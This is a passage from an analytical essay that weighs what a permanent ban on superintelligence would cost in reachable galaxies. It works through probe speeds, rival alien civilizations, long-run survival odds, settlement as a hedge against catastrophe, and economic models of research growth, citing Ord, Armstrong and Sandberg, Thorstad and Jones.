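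3 × 1 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or roughly one part in five billion. The older measurements that Armstrong and Sandberg used imply a limit of about 15.5 billion light years, which gives almost the same yearly loss.

If humans without superintelligence took 10,000 years longer to launch their first probes, they would lose about two millionths of the reachable volume. At Ord's estimate of about three galaxies lost per year, that is 30,000 galaxies. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the relative loss is what matters, even though the absolute loss is enormous. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the volume, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%.

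Stars also burn fuel before ships reach them, but this loss is small too, because stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. A civilization that could extract energy from matter in some other way, such as by dropping it toward black holes, could still use nearly all of that mass. Even one that needed starlight would have plenty of time. Ord calculates that ships traveling at any constant speed would need at most 60 billion years to reach 90% of the galaxies they could ever reach, and the smallest stars burn for trillions of years.

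All these figures assume dark energy stays at a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, Ord notes, there would be no limit on the number of galaxies ships could eventually reach, and being slow would matter much less. But if dark energy grew denser over time, the expansion could tear galaxies and even atoms apart at some finite date, and both delay and slowness would matter more.

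### Galaxies within reach at each speed

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at 50% of the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, compared with 762 million at 80% and 4.13 billion at 99%. The slowest of these fleets would reach less than 3% as many galaxies as the fastest. A civilization would have to wait about 20 billion years to lose as much by starting late.

Part of the reason is that volume grows with the cube of distance, so halving the distance that ships can travel cuts the volume they can reach to an eighth. The rest is due to the expansion of space, which slows anything that coasts through it. A probe launched at 99% of light speed can lose half its momentum and still move at 96% of light speed, but the speed of a probe launched at 50% falls almost in proportion to its momentum.

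Armstrong and Sandberg give no figures for slower ships, but the same physics supplies them. The greatest comoving distance *D* that a coasting ship can cover is

*D* = (*c*/*H*₀) ∫₀¹ [*pu* ÷ √(1 + *p*²*u*²)] ÷ √(Ωₘ*u*³ + Ω_Λ) d*u*.

Here *p* is the launch speed *v* as a fraction of light speed *c*, multiplied by the Lorentz factor 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). *u* is the scale of the universe at launch divided by its scale at a later moment, so it falls from 1 toward 0 during the journey. The expression in square brackets is the ship's speed at that later moment. *H*₀ is the present expansion rate, and *c*/*H*₀ is 13.8 billion light years on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. Matter makes up Ωₘ = 0.27 of the universe's energy, and dark energy makes up Ω_Λ = 0.73.

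At half the speed of light, *p* is 0.577 and the integral is 0.294, so *D* is about 4.0 billion light years, which matches Armstrong and Sandberg's result. At a tenth of light speed, the integral falls to 0.055 and *D* to 760 million light years. Scaling their galaxy count by volume then gives

116 million × (0.76 ÷ 4.04)³ ≈ 750,000 galaxies.

Ships can get much farther by stopping to found settlements that each build new probes and launch them at full speed, because the fleet never slows down for long. Its reach is then its speed, as a fraction of light speed, multiplied by the distance that light can travel. In the table, a dagger marks new calculations from Armstrong and Sandberg's parameters; the other figures are theirs.

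| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached by coasting | Galaxies reached by relaunching |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94,000† | 800,000† |
| 10% | 750,000† | 6 million† |
| 20% | 6 million† | 50 million† |
| 50% | 116 million | 800 million† |
| 80% | 762 million | 3.3 billion† |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 6.2 billion† |

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) reports a similar gain from stopping. A probe that travels at half the speed of light and gets back up to speed once every billion years goes 86% farther than one that only coasts. Stopping constantly would raise the gain only to 90%. The time spent at each stop hardly matters. At a tenth of light speed, travelling as far as Andromeda takes 25 million years, so even the 1,000 years that Freitas's replicator needs to produce its first probe would add only 0.004%.

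The figures become less reliable at low speeds because they are based on an even spread of galaxies, which is roughly accurate only over distances of 300 million light years or more. Ord warns that below about 2% of light speed, the number of galaxies within reach depends heavily on how they cluster nearby. Below about 0.2%, a ship leaving from the Sun's position could not easily escape the Milky Way.

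With relaunching, a fleet that travels 1% slower loses 1% of its reach, the same loss as starting about 165 million years later, when the 16.5-billion-light-year limit will have shrunk by 1%. A fleet traveling at half the speed of light could make up for a 10,000-year delay by going about 90 meters per second faster. A civilization should therefore be willing to spend a very long time improving its engines, even for a small gain in speed.

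### Whether faster ships need superintelligence

Stopping is the hardest part of fast travel because a probe must carry its own fuel for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that to deliver a 30-gram replicator, stopping from 80% of light speed, an antimatter probe needs a launch mass of about 200 grams, a fusion probe 13.6 tonnes and a fission probe 32 million tonnes. To stop from 99%, the fission probe would have to weigh more than Jupiter.

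Slower probes need much less fuel. With the same fission engine, stopping from a tenth of light speed takes a launch mass only about 12.5 times the mass delivered, so a heavy 500-tonne replicator would need a probe of about 6,300 tonnes. Mercury's uranium could fuel around 500 million heavy probes at this speed, compared with only about 5,000 at half the speed of light. Slow ships therefore suit a civilization with crude technology, and they could still reach about six million galaxies if they relaunched at every stop.

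That would be only a thousandth of what the fastest fleet could reach. If a permanent ban on superintelligence limited humans to a tenth of light speed forever, they would lose nearly all of the cosmic endowment, even though they would settle millions of galaxies. A permanent limit of 80% of light speed would be much less serious, since a relaunching fleet would still reach more than half as many galaxies as one traveling at 99%. At 50%, it would reach about 13% as many.

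A superintelligence could probably design a fast engine much sooner than human engineers, but the time saved matters little by itself. If humans took a million years longer to develop the same engine, they would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. The ban would lose them many galaxies only if a superintelligence could build some engine that humans with tool AI would never manage to build.

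Nothing in Armstrong and Sandberg's list is clearly of that kind. Fusion powers the stars, and engineers have studied fusion rockets for decades. Antimatter is more doubtful, because a probe would need kilograms of it and physicists have made less than a millionth of a gram. But the obstacles look like energy, cost and safe storage, which a large and patient civilization could divide among many teams. Magnetic sails might let fast probes brake without carrying so much fuel.

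A superintelligence would face the same physical limits. Sandberg calculates that gas between the stars would heat a one-meter cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, though a long, thin probe could go faster. For a fleet that relaunches, going from 99% of light speed to light speed itself would add only about 3% to the volume within reach.

People could also leave early in slow ships while others kept working on better engines at home. They could send a new design by radio, which would overtake the ships in flight and reach the settlements at the frontier in time for their next launch. As long as the improvement came within a few million years, the slow start would make almost no difference.

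Early settlements could even help a slow civilization catch up. Sandberg gives an example in which one group sends a probe to a destination 200 light years away at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. A second group can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. If the second group first settles nearby star systems and then uses their energy for one fast launch, its probe can arrive in 214 years. The example shows the benefit of more energy, but it assumes that both groups can convert matter into energy perfectly and so leaves out how to invent the engine.

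### Racing other civilizations

Another civilization spreading through the same galaxies would set an earlier deadline than the expansion of the universe does. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of how soon that might happen. It models "grabby" aliens, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there.

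If evolution must get through several very unlikely steps to produce a civilization, most civilizations should appear late, on planets around small stars that burn far longer than the Sun, and humans would be surprisingly early. To explain this, Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby aliens will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that sees an empty sky has to appear before then.

The model has three parameters. The history of life on Earth suggests how many unlikely steps there were, and when humanity appeared suggests how often grabby civilizations appear. The third parameter is how fast these civilizations expand. Slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived, but light from very fast ones would arrive only shortly before they did. Since astronomers see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that such aliens probably travel at more than half the speed of light.

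On these estimates, grabby aliens already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Humanity's descendants would meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years, and each civilization would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Hanson and colleagues count many small galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg leave out, so by the count used in the table above, each would get about 20,000 to six million. Even with superintelligence, humanity would get a thousandth or less of the 6.2 billion galaxies it could reach if it were alone.

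A late start costs more in such a race. Suppose that humans and aliens travel equally fast and would meet in *T* years if humans left now. If humans wait *d* years, the aliens use that time to cover ground, and the two meet closer to Earth. Humans lose a share *d*/2*T* of the distance they would have covered, and so about

3*d* ÷ 2*T*

of the volume. With *T* at 500 million years, a 10,000-year delay costs 30 parts in a million instead of two. A million-year delay costs 0.3% instead of 0.02%. These losses are about 16 times as large as before, but they are still small compared with the stakes, and a delay that made survival even one percentage point likelier would easily be worth it.

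Slow ships would also lose territory to faster rivals. If aliens were closing in from every side at half the speed of light, and their nearest frontier were now 500 million light years away, human ships traveling at the same speed would meet them 250 million light years from home. At a tenth of light speed, human ships would get only 83 million light years, a third as far, and humans would hold about 1/27 as much space. If humans were alone and relaunched at every stop, the same drop in speed would leave them with 1/125 as much. Rivals therefore reduce the space humans could claim, but they also reduce the fraction lost to slower ships, because even a fast fleet would soon reach the aliens' border.

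This assumes that borders hold. Hanson and colleagues assume this only for simplicity and allow that civilizations might fight. Sandberg gives a reason to expect peace, which is that a defender could destroy its own resources instead of surrendering them, leaving an invader with nothing to gain. But the threat works only if the invader wants nothing except resources and the defender can react in time, which humans without superintelligence might not manage.

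*Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) argues that fear of such rivals would itself push civilizations to expand, because any species that learned that others could exist would have reason to settle every galaxy within reach as a defense. The paper concludes that if travel between galaxies is practical, there must be fewer than about one technological civilization for every hundred galaxies like the Milky Way, or one of them would already be here. That upper limit still allows for a great many rivals among billions of galaxies.

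How seriously to take the race with alien civilizations depends on the grabby aliens model, whose premises are disputed. Some biologists and astronomers now argue that human evolution did not involve several very unlikely steps. If they are right, humans may not be early, and the model loses its main support. Humans may also be alone in the observable universe, in which case the expansion of the universe would be the only deadline for a very long time.

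Aliens may also be harder to see than the model assumes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that machines could spread without making large visible changes to galaxies, so an apparently untouched sky is weak evidence that nobody is expanding. Ord adds that a civilization could delay any visible activity until the light could no longer warn its rivals. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, the empty sky no longer shows that aliens are fast. Rivals could then be slower than half the speed of light, which would help humans if their ships are slow, but one might also be much closer than expected.

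Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, find a different reason to expect low speeds. They use the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule on which people should favor theories that predict more observers in their own situation. Fast expanders fill the universe sooner and leave less room for new civilizations like humanity, so the rule favors slow ones. The volume that a civilization fills grows with the cube of its speed *v*, and Olson and Ord find that the probability given to each top speed should be divided by *v*³. Someone who began by thinking that 10% and 90% of light speed were equally likely to be the practical limit would end up favoring 10% by

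(0.9 ÷ 0.1)³ = 729 to 1.

A thorough search of the sky that found no expanding civilizations would reverse part of this shift, and someone who rejects the self-indication assumption need not make the shift in the first place. But if the practical limit is about a tenth of light speed, it applies to aliens and superintelligences too. Human-built ships would then be much closer to the best possible ones than they appear in the table, and a ban on superintelligence would lose few galaxies because of slower ships.

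## Whether a civilization without superintelligence would last long enough

A civilization that started expanding 10,000 years late would lose about two millionths of the galaxies it could have reached, provided it survived the wait. Humans without superintelligence would have to survive until they had self-supporting settlements around other stars, or had at least launched probes that could found them. After that, losing Earth would no longer end the expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the key inventions within a few millennia, so a reasonable test is whether such a civilization could last 1,000 to 10,000 years.

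### How quickly small risks add up

If a civilization faces the same small chance *r* of destruction every year, its chance of lasting *T* years is

(1 − *r*)ᵀ ≈ e⁻ʳᵀ.

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He does not expect the risk to stay that high. If it did, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, and for a hundred centuries about one in 80 million.

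A ban on superintelligence would improve these odds, but lasting 10,000 years would still be very unlikely. The largest part of Ord's figure is a one-in-ten risk from misaligned AI, and his estimates for all other risks come to just under 9%. If a ban removed the AI risk completely and the other risks recurred every century, civilization would have about a 40% chance of lasting 1,000 years and a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, up from one in 80 million.

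The risk of extinction from natural causes is far lower. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate this risk from the fact that Homo sapiens has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−200,000μ). They conclude that the natural rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, where this chance is 10%, and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, where it is about one in a million. If the count starts with the genus Homo, two million years ago, the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000.

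This reasoning could mislead, because people can only study a past that their ancestors survived. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, any scientists would look back on a long history of survival, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, so their scientists would see a short history. In their simplest model, this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if science was almost impossible to develop early. The limits also fit the fossil record of other mammals, for which the highest estimate is about two extinctions per million years of a species' existence.

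| Risk, if it never changed | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six per century (Ord's total) | 16% | 1 in 80 million | Practically zero |
| Just under 9% per century (Ord's total without AI) | 40% | 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 87,000 per year (limit for nature) | 99% | 89% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 870,000 per year (stricter limit for nature) | 99.9% | 99% | 32% |

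Survival for 10,000 years therefore depends mainly on dangers that people create, and we can't estimate those from humanity's long record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

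To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a civilization would have to keep its risk from all sources below an average of 0.7% per century. That is less than a tenth of Ord's figure excluding AI risk.

### The time of perils

Many longtermists accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now because people gained the power to destroy themselves before learning to manage it, but that it will later fall permanently to a very low level. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that longtermists who think the present risk is high need this hypothesis to claim that reducing that risk has astronomical value.

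His simplest model gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. A 20% risk makes the future worth four centuries like this one, while a 0.1% risk makes it worth 999. Removing all of this century's risk adds only the value of one century, however large *r* is, because the survivors face the same risk in the next century.

Cutting this century's risk is worth much more if the danger ends soon. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting it by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century during a dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterward. The cut is worth 16 centuries if that period lasts two centuries, 0.4 if it lasts twenty and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. He compares the short period to a weekend on which someone has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on staying alive, but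 if the same daily risk lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they spent.

A permanent ban would lower the risk in each century but might also make the dangerous period longer. At a risk of just under 9% per century, civilization would have a 63% chance of surviving a dangerous period of five centuries, a 40% chance of surviving ten, and a 1% chance of surviving fifty. It would need to become much safer within a few centuries, probably long before it could settle other stars.

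Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the dangerous period to end: growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space. He finds all three inconclusive. He sets aside the argument that AI could end it, because that argument raises too many questions for one paper. A civilization that permanently banned superintelligence could not use it to become safer, so it would have to rely on the other three.

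### Why the risk may not be constant

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, uses the example of the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change that used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The reply calls the estimate for a century plausible but the one for 10,000 years much too low, because nobody knows that the risk is constant.

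Nobody knows how high it is, either, and this uncertainty raises the odds of lasting a long time. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds both estimates equally credible should average the chances of survival, not the rates. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then

½ × e⁻¹⁰ + ½ × e⁻¹ ≈ 18%.

Averaging the two rates would have given only 0.4%. Nearly all of the 18% comes from the possibility that the world is relatively safe.

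*Extinction risk and longtermism* also suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will make humanity safe for good. Even 5% of the cosmic endowment would be enormously valuable to a longtermist. But the author told a commenter that the figure was a subjective judgment, and one of the main examples behind it is a benevolent superintelligence that neutralizes other dangers. Without superintelligence, the estimate should be lower unless something else could provide the same protection.

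Some dangers may also occur only once. Every year with nuclear weapons brings another chance of nuclear war, whereas people who survive the arrival of superintelligence may never face that danger again. This is a good reason not to assume that Ord's one-in-six risk will recur. It is less reassuring under a permanent ban on superintelligence, because each year would bring some chance that somebody would build it.

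Finally, most disasters would leave survivors. Nuclear war might destroy civilization without killing everyone, and if the survivors took 10,000 years to rebuild, they would still lose almost none of the reachable galaxies. A civilization could therefore collapse several times and still reach other stars. This doesn't improve the figures in the table, because Ord's estimates already leave out disasters from which humanity recovers.

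### Settlements too far apart to die together

A disaster that destroys one world may spare another. Suppose humanity has self-supporting settlements on three worlds, each settlement faces a 9% chance of destruction per century, and survivors always rebuild any lost settlements before the next century begins. If disasters strike independently, the chance of losing all three in one century is 0.09³, or 0.07%, which gives civilization a 93% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if each century also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once, the chance of lasting that long falls to about a third, and adding more settlements cannot raise it much.

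Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, says that settling other worlds removes only the risks that those worlds do not share. Thorstad thinks these are a small part of the total. Settlement is a good defense against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. The larger dangers are engineered diseases and misaligned AI. Anyone able to kill every person on Earth with a disease could probably get it to Mars too. Thorstad accepts that light years of empty space might protect humanity's distant descendants, but he expects that protection to be many millennia away.

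A ban on superintelligence makes settling other planets more useful than Ord suggests. He writes in *The Precipice* that disease, war and tyranny on one planet would make the same disaster somewhat more likely on others, while misaligned AI would probably affect them all. A ban that worked would remove the danger of misaligned AI, and distance can reduce most of the dangers that would remain. For example, a ship's crew carrying a deadly infection would fall ill long before the end of an 84-year voyage to Proxima Centauri. Someone could send a virus's design by radio, but a person at the other end would have to make it.

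*Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that some settlements would cut off contact deliberately, perhaps for religious reasons or to protect humanity from disasters elsewhere. If there were ten in the solar system, only a few would need to survive. Readers of the post objected that an attacker could send automated killer probes, which would travel more easily than settlers. They also argued that people on another planet would probably need technology at least as good as today's to stay alive, so settlers on Mars would suffocate after a collapse that people on Earth could survive by going back to farming.

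A settlement is therefore a full backup for Earth only once it can make everything it needs. Stross thought this would take at least hundreds of thousands of people, and a study Gottlieb cites implies a Martian colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million. Even at a 9% risk per century, civilization would probably survive a wait of a century or two. A colony could be useful sooner if it could outlast a nuclear winter or a pandemic and then send people back to Earth. In *Security Among The Stars*, Chris argues that well-planned settlements could add significant security at a manageable cost.

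### Whether settlers would endanger one another

Others, such as the political scientist Daniel Deudney in *Dark Skies* (2020), believe that settling space would make extinction more likely. According to The Space Review, Deudney concludes that people should not settle space at all, or should wait at least several centuries. He puts settlement in the same category of danger as nuclear war. Gottlieb lists the ways Deudney thinks settlement could lead to catastrophe: more violent wars, asteroids diverted toward Earth, weaker restraints on dangerous technology, totalitarian rule, descendants who become alien to one another, and unforeseen hazards.

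The philosopher Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, similarly argued in 2018 that settlers would evolve into many species with different values, that no central government could keep the peace among them, and that they would live in constant fear of attack. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), replies that interstellar war would rarely be worth fighting, because attackers would face a long and expensive voyage, defenders would have every advantage in preparing for them, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources.

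Torres also imagined weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would require as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy, and would take at least tens of millions of years. He adds that people who stayed on Earth would grow more diverse too, and could attack one another much more easily.

Parts of this reply are weaker for a civilization under a permanent ban. Ćirković expects minds that are no longer biological to lose the aggression that humans evolved, but a strict ban might keep humans biological. He also grants that an attacker with a huge technological advantage could overcome the defenders, though he thinks such an imbalance between human factions is very unlikely. A faction that secretly built a superintelligence might have that advantage.

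Deudney fears that settlers would abandon restraints on superintelligence, and Gottlieb's reply has a similar difficulty. Gottlieb argues that settlers would know that distance could not protect them from superintelligence, and that if it ever exists, it will probably arrive before or alongside large-scale settlement. The first argument depends on every settlement continuing to see the danger the same way, and the second doesn't apply if a ban holds on Earth.

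Asteroids are another point of disagreement. Gottlieb notes that bases across the solar system could reach a larger number of dangerous asteroids, and reach them sooner, than a defense based only on Earth. The benefit is real but small, since Ćirković gives the usual estimate of the risk as about one in 100 million per year. Even a low chance that someone would deliberately aim an asteroid at Earth could outweigh this benefit.

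The critics' fears seem to apply more to settlements within the solar system than to settlements around different stars. Settlements on Mars and in the asteroid belt would be close enough to attack one another within months, and Deudney warns that powerful lasers could cross the inner solar system about as fast as missiles now cross the Earth. Settlements around different stars would have years of warning of an approaching fleet. The most dangerous period may therefore come between the first colonies and the first starships.

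If humanity waited several centuries, as Deudney proposes, it would lose almost none of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. But if the risk of existential catastrophe is just under 9% per century, humanity would have a 37% chance of suffering one during a five-century wait. Waiting makes sense only if people can make Earth safer in the meantime.

### Defenses built with tool AI

Tool AI could provide much of the help against new bioweapons that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. It could search sewage for unfamiliar genes, design vaccines within days and help engineers make better protective equipment. Filters and ultraviolet lamps could clean indoor air even if nobody had identified the disease. Stored food and sealed refuges would protect people if these measures failed, and small local factories would help survivors rebuild.

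However, a program that helps someone design a vaccine may help someone else design a virus. Defenses make civilization safer in the long run only if they improve faster than the means of attack.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) offers an economic reason to expect this. In his model, existential risk is proportional to

*C*ᵋ ÷ *H*ᵝ,

where *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety measures, and *ε* and *β* set how strongly each affects the risk. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they devote a growing share of labor and research to safety. If *ε* and *β* are both 1, a society that doubles consumption and quadruples safety cuts the risk in half. Aschenbrenner shows that under a range of assumptions, risk first rises and then falls exponentially toward zero.

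Civilization could last indefinitely if the risk of catastrophe fell exponentially. For example, if the risk started at 9% per century and halved every century, the sum of all future risks would be finite, and civilization would have about an 83% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but has several doubts. The greatest dangers come from new technology, not from consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. Ord, for instance, opposes research on deflecting asteroids because people might misuse it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather leave the expense to others. A ban would remove one dangerous technology but leave the other problems. A shrinking population would also have fewer people to do the safety work.

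### How long institutions can last

Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and acquire collective virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad doubts that this would reduce risk enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would want to protect twenty times as many people as before. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be only about sixfold. He considers even a twentyfold increase far too small to make existential risk reduction astronomically valuable.

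It might be enough to reach the stars, though. If twenty times as much concern cut the risk twentyfold, from 9% to 0.45% per century, civilization would have a 64% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But risk may not fall in proportion to concern, and a lack of unity is not the only problem. Thorstad accepts that citizens' assemblies and official representatives for future generations can make governments more patient, but he suspects voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

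*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), argues that advanced AI could make institutions far more durable. Human institutions change because their members die and successors interpret the founders' aims differently. An institution run by artificial general intelligence could store its goals as exact digital data, compare copies to remove errors, and consult an unaltered copy of an earlier mind when a new question arose. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it had no rivals strong enough to overthrow it.

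The argument that AI could make institutions last this long requires AI about as capable as humans, not superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone might therefore allow such institutions, while a ban on general human-level AI would prevent them. Tool AI could preserve the text of a treaty perfectly for 10,000 years and help inspectors find violations, but about 400 generations would have to decide what the treaty meant and whether to enforce it. There is also a serious danger that a tyranny could use the same methods to last forever.

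The Catholic Church, at nearly 2,000 years old, is among the oldest large organizations. A 2,000-year record makes a yearly failure rate above about 1 in 870 unlikely, by the method Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply to human survival. An institution with that rate would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The Church's true rate could be much lower, but it is one of very few organizations to have lasted so long, so its record exaggerates how durable a typical one is.

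Civilization can survive the fall of any particular institution, as it survived the fall of Rome. A ban on superintelligence is more fragile, because a single lapse could give someone time to build it. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, its chance of failing each year must be below about one in 14,000. For a million years, the limit is about one in 1.4 million. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, 33 years after the treaty came into force. H.F., the Effective Altruism Forum user who had defended a future without advanced AI, later concluded that permanently stopping technological progress was unrealistic and questioned whether even a long pause in AI was possible.

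Settling other stars would make the ban even harder to enforce. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which implies that no government could control places more than about six light months away. Proxima Centauri is more than eight times as far. Settlements distant enough to survive a disaster on Earth would therefore be too distant for Earth to police, and each would have to choose to keep the ban. A thousand settlements would have a 50% chance of all keeping it for 10,000 years only if each had about a 1 in 14 million chance per year of breaking it.

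## Whether technology would keep advancing under a permanent ban

Even if humanity survived for another 10,000 years, it would still have to invent the technology to reach the stars, above all a factory that can copy itself and an engine that can stop a fast ship. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of a few millennia assumes that research continues, but some economic models suggest that research could slow almost to a halt without much help from AI.

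### Why progress could stall

In many models of long-run growth, living standards rise because people have new ideas, which everyone can then use. The growth rate in these models is the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that achievement per researcher is falling sharply across many industries and products. For example, doubling the density of computer chips about every two years, the trend known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

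The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if the number of people falls as well. The simplest version of his equation is

growth rate of *A* = *αN* ÷ *A*ᵝ,

where *A* is the level of technology, *N* is the number of people, *α* measures how inventive they are, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Industry studies suggest that *β* is about 3. Each time technology doubles, the same number of people can then improve it only an eighth as fast, so steady growth requires an ever larger population.

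The population may soon shrink instead. It takes slightly more than two children per woman to keep a population constant, and in rich countries the average is already below two. Suppose that technology now improves by 1% a year and that the population falls by 1% a year. Technology then never rises above

∛(1 + 3 × 1% ÷ 1%) = ∛4 ≈ 1.59

times its present level. Other plausible values give a ceiling of about 1.9. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards level off while the population dwindles toward zero. Eight billion people declining at that rate would be gone in about 2,300 years.

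Jones presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. He suggests it could be avoided if AI produced enough ideas to keep growth going, if medicine reduced death rates almost to zero, or if groups with large families came to make up most of the population. A ban on superintelligence would limit only the first of these. If the ban allowed emulated humans, they would also count as researchers, and their number would not depend on birth rates. But in Jones's model, even the best policy on births leads to an empty planet if the population shrinks for too long before people adopt it.

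A constant population does much better, though progress becomes very slow. With *β* at 3, technology after *t* years is ∛(1 + 0.03*t*) times its present level. After 10,000 years it would be 6.7 times as high, the same increase as 190 years of growth at 1% a year.

### When AI does part of the research

Lecture slides by Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extend the equation to research that people share with machines. Research consists of many tasks, all of them essential, and machines gradually take over more of them. People then concentrate on the tasks that remain. The long-run growth rate of technology becomes

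(*g*_C + *g*_S) ÷ *β*,

where *g*_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers and *g*_C is the boost from continuing automation. A shrinking population makes *g*_S negative, but technology can keep advancing as long as *g*_C is large enough to outweigh it.

The boost equals the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, divided by 1 − *σ*, where *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets *σ* at 0.3. It estimates that people did 67% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the human share shrank by about 1.7% a year. This estimate is rough because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines had taken over. If research followed the same pattern, the boost, *g*_C, would be 1.7% ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4%. Even with a population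 falling by 1% a year, technology would improve by (2.4% − 1%) ÷ 3, or nearly 0.5% a year.

Rapid growth could continue only while machines kept taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti compare an economy in which machines eventually do every task with one in which a few percent of tasks always need a person. Growth explodes in the first economy. In the second, it falls to a low rate that depends on how quickly people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. They call these tasks weak links because a shortage of any one holds back the whole economy. If machines did a third of the economy's work at infinite speed and nothing else changed, output would rise by only 18%.

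A ban on AI that can do everything people do would keep some weak links in place. The blog Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's scenarios are much too slow, partly because AI will be more general than they suppose. In their fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13% a year in 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%. A ban would make these slower scenarios more believable, because general-purpose AI is the kind most likely to be illegal.

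Tools could still provide a very large one-time gain. Suppose they took over 95% of the research tasks that people do now, and did them so fast that only the human tasks held anything up. The effect would be the same as multiplying the number of researchers by

20^(1/0.7) ≈ 72.

The table combines this with the growth equation, using *β* = 3 and present growth of 1% a year. The figures in brackets are the number of years the same progress would take at 1% a year.

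| Population | Technology after 10,000 years, with people doing their present share of research | The same, with tools doing 95% of people's present research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% a year until nobody is left | 1.6 times today's level (46 years) | 6 times (180 years) |
| Stays constant | 6.7 times (190 years) | 28 times (330 years) |
| Grows by 0.1% a year | 87 times (450 years) | 360 times (590 years) |

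In the last row, the population grows 22,000-fold, to about 180 trillion. Earth could not hold that many people, but a Dyson swarm of space habitats would have room for 10¹⁶. Settling the solar system could therefore help support the research needed to settle other stars. The table also shows that the birth rate matters about as much as the tools. A constant population doing research much as people do now gets slightly further than a shrinking one with tools 72 times as productive.

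### Vinge's futures without a singularity

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge is best known for predicting a technological singularity, the creation of minds that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he imagined tens of thousands of years without one, though he still thought it was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

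His story begins with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which programmers never learn to write software that uses the power of new hardware. Large automation projects fail so badly that customers stop wanting faster chips. Manufacturers slow down, and then basic research on materials stagnates, partly because it depended on new generations of computers. Nanotechnology that could assemble almost anything remains out of reach.

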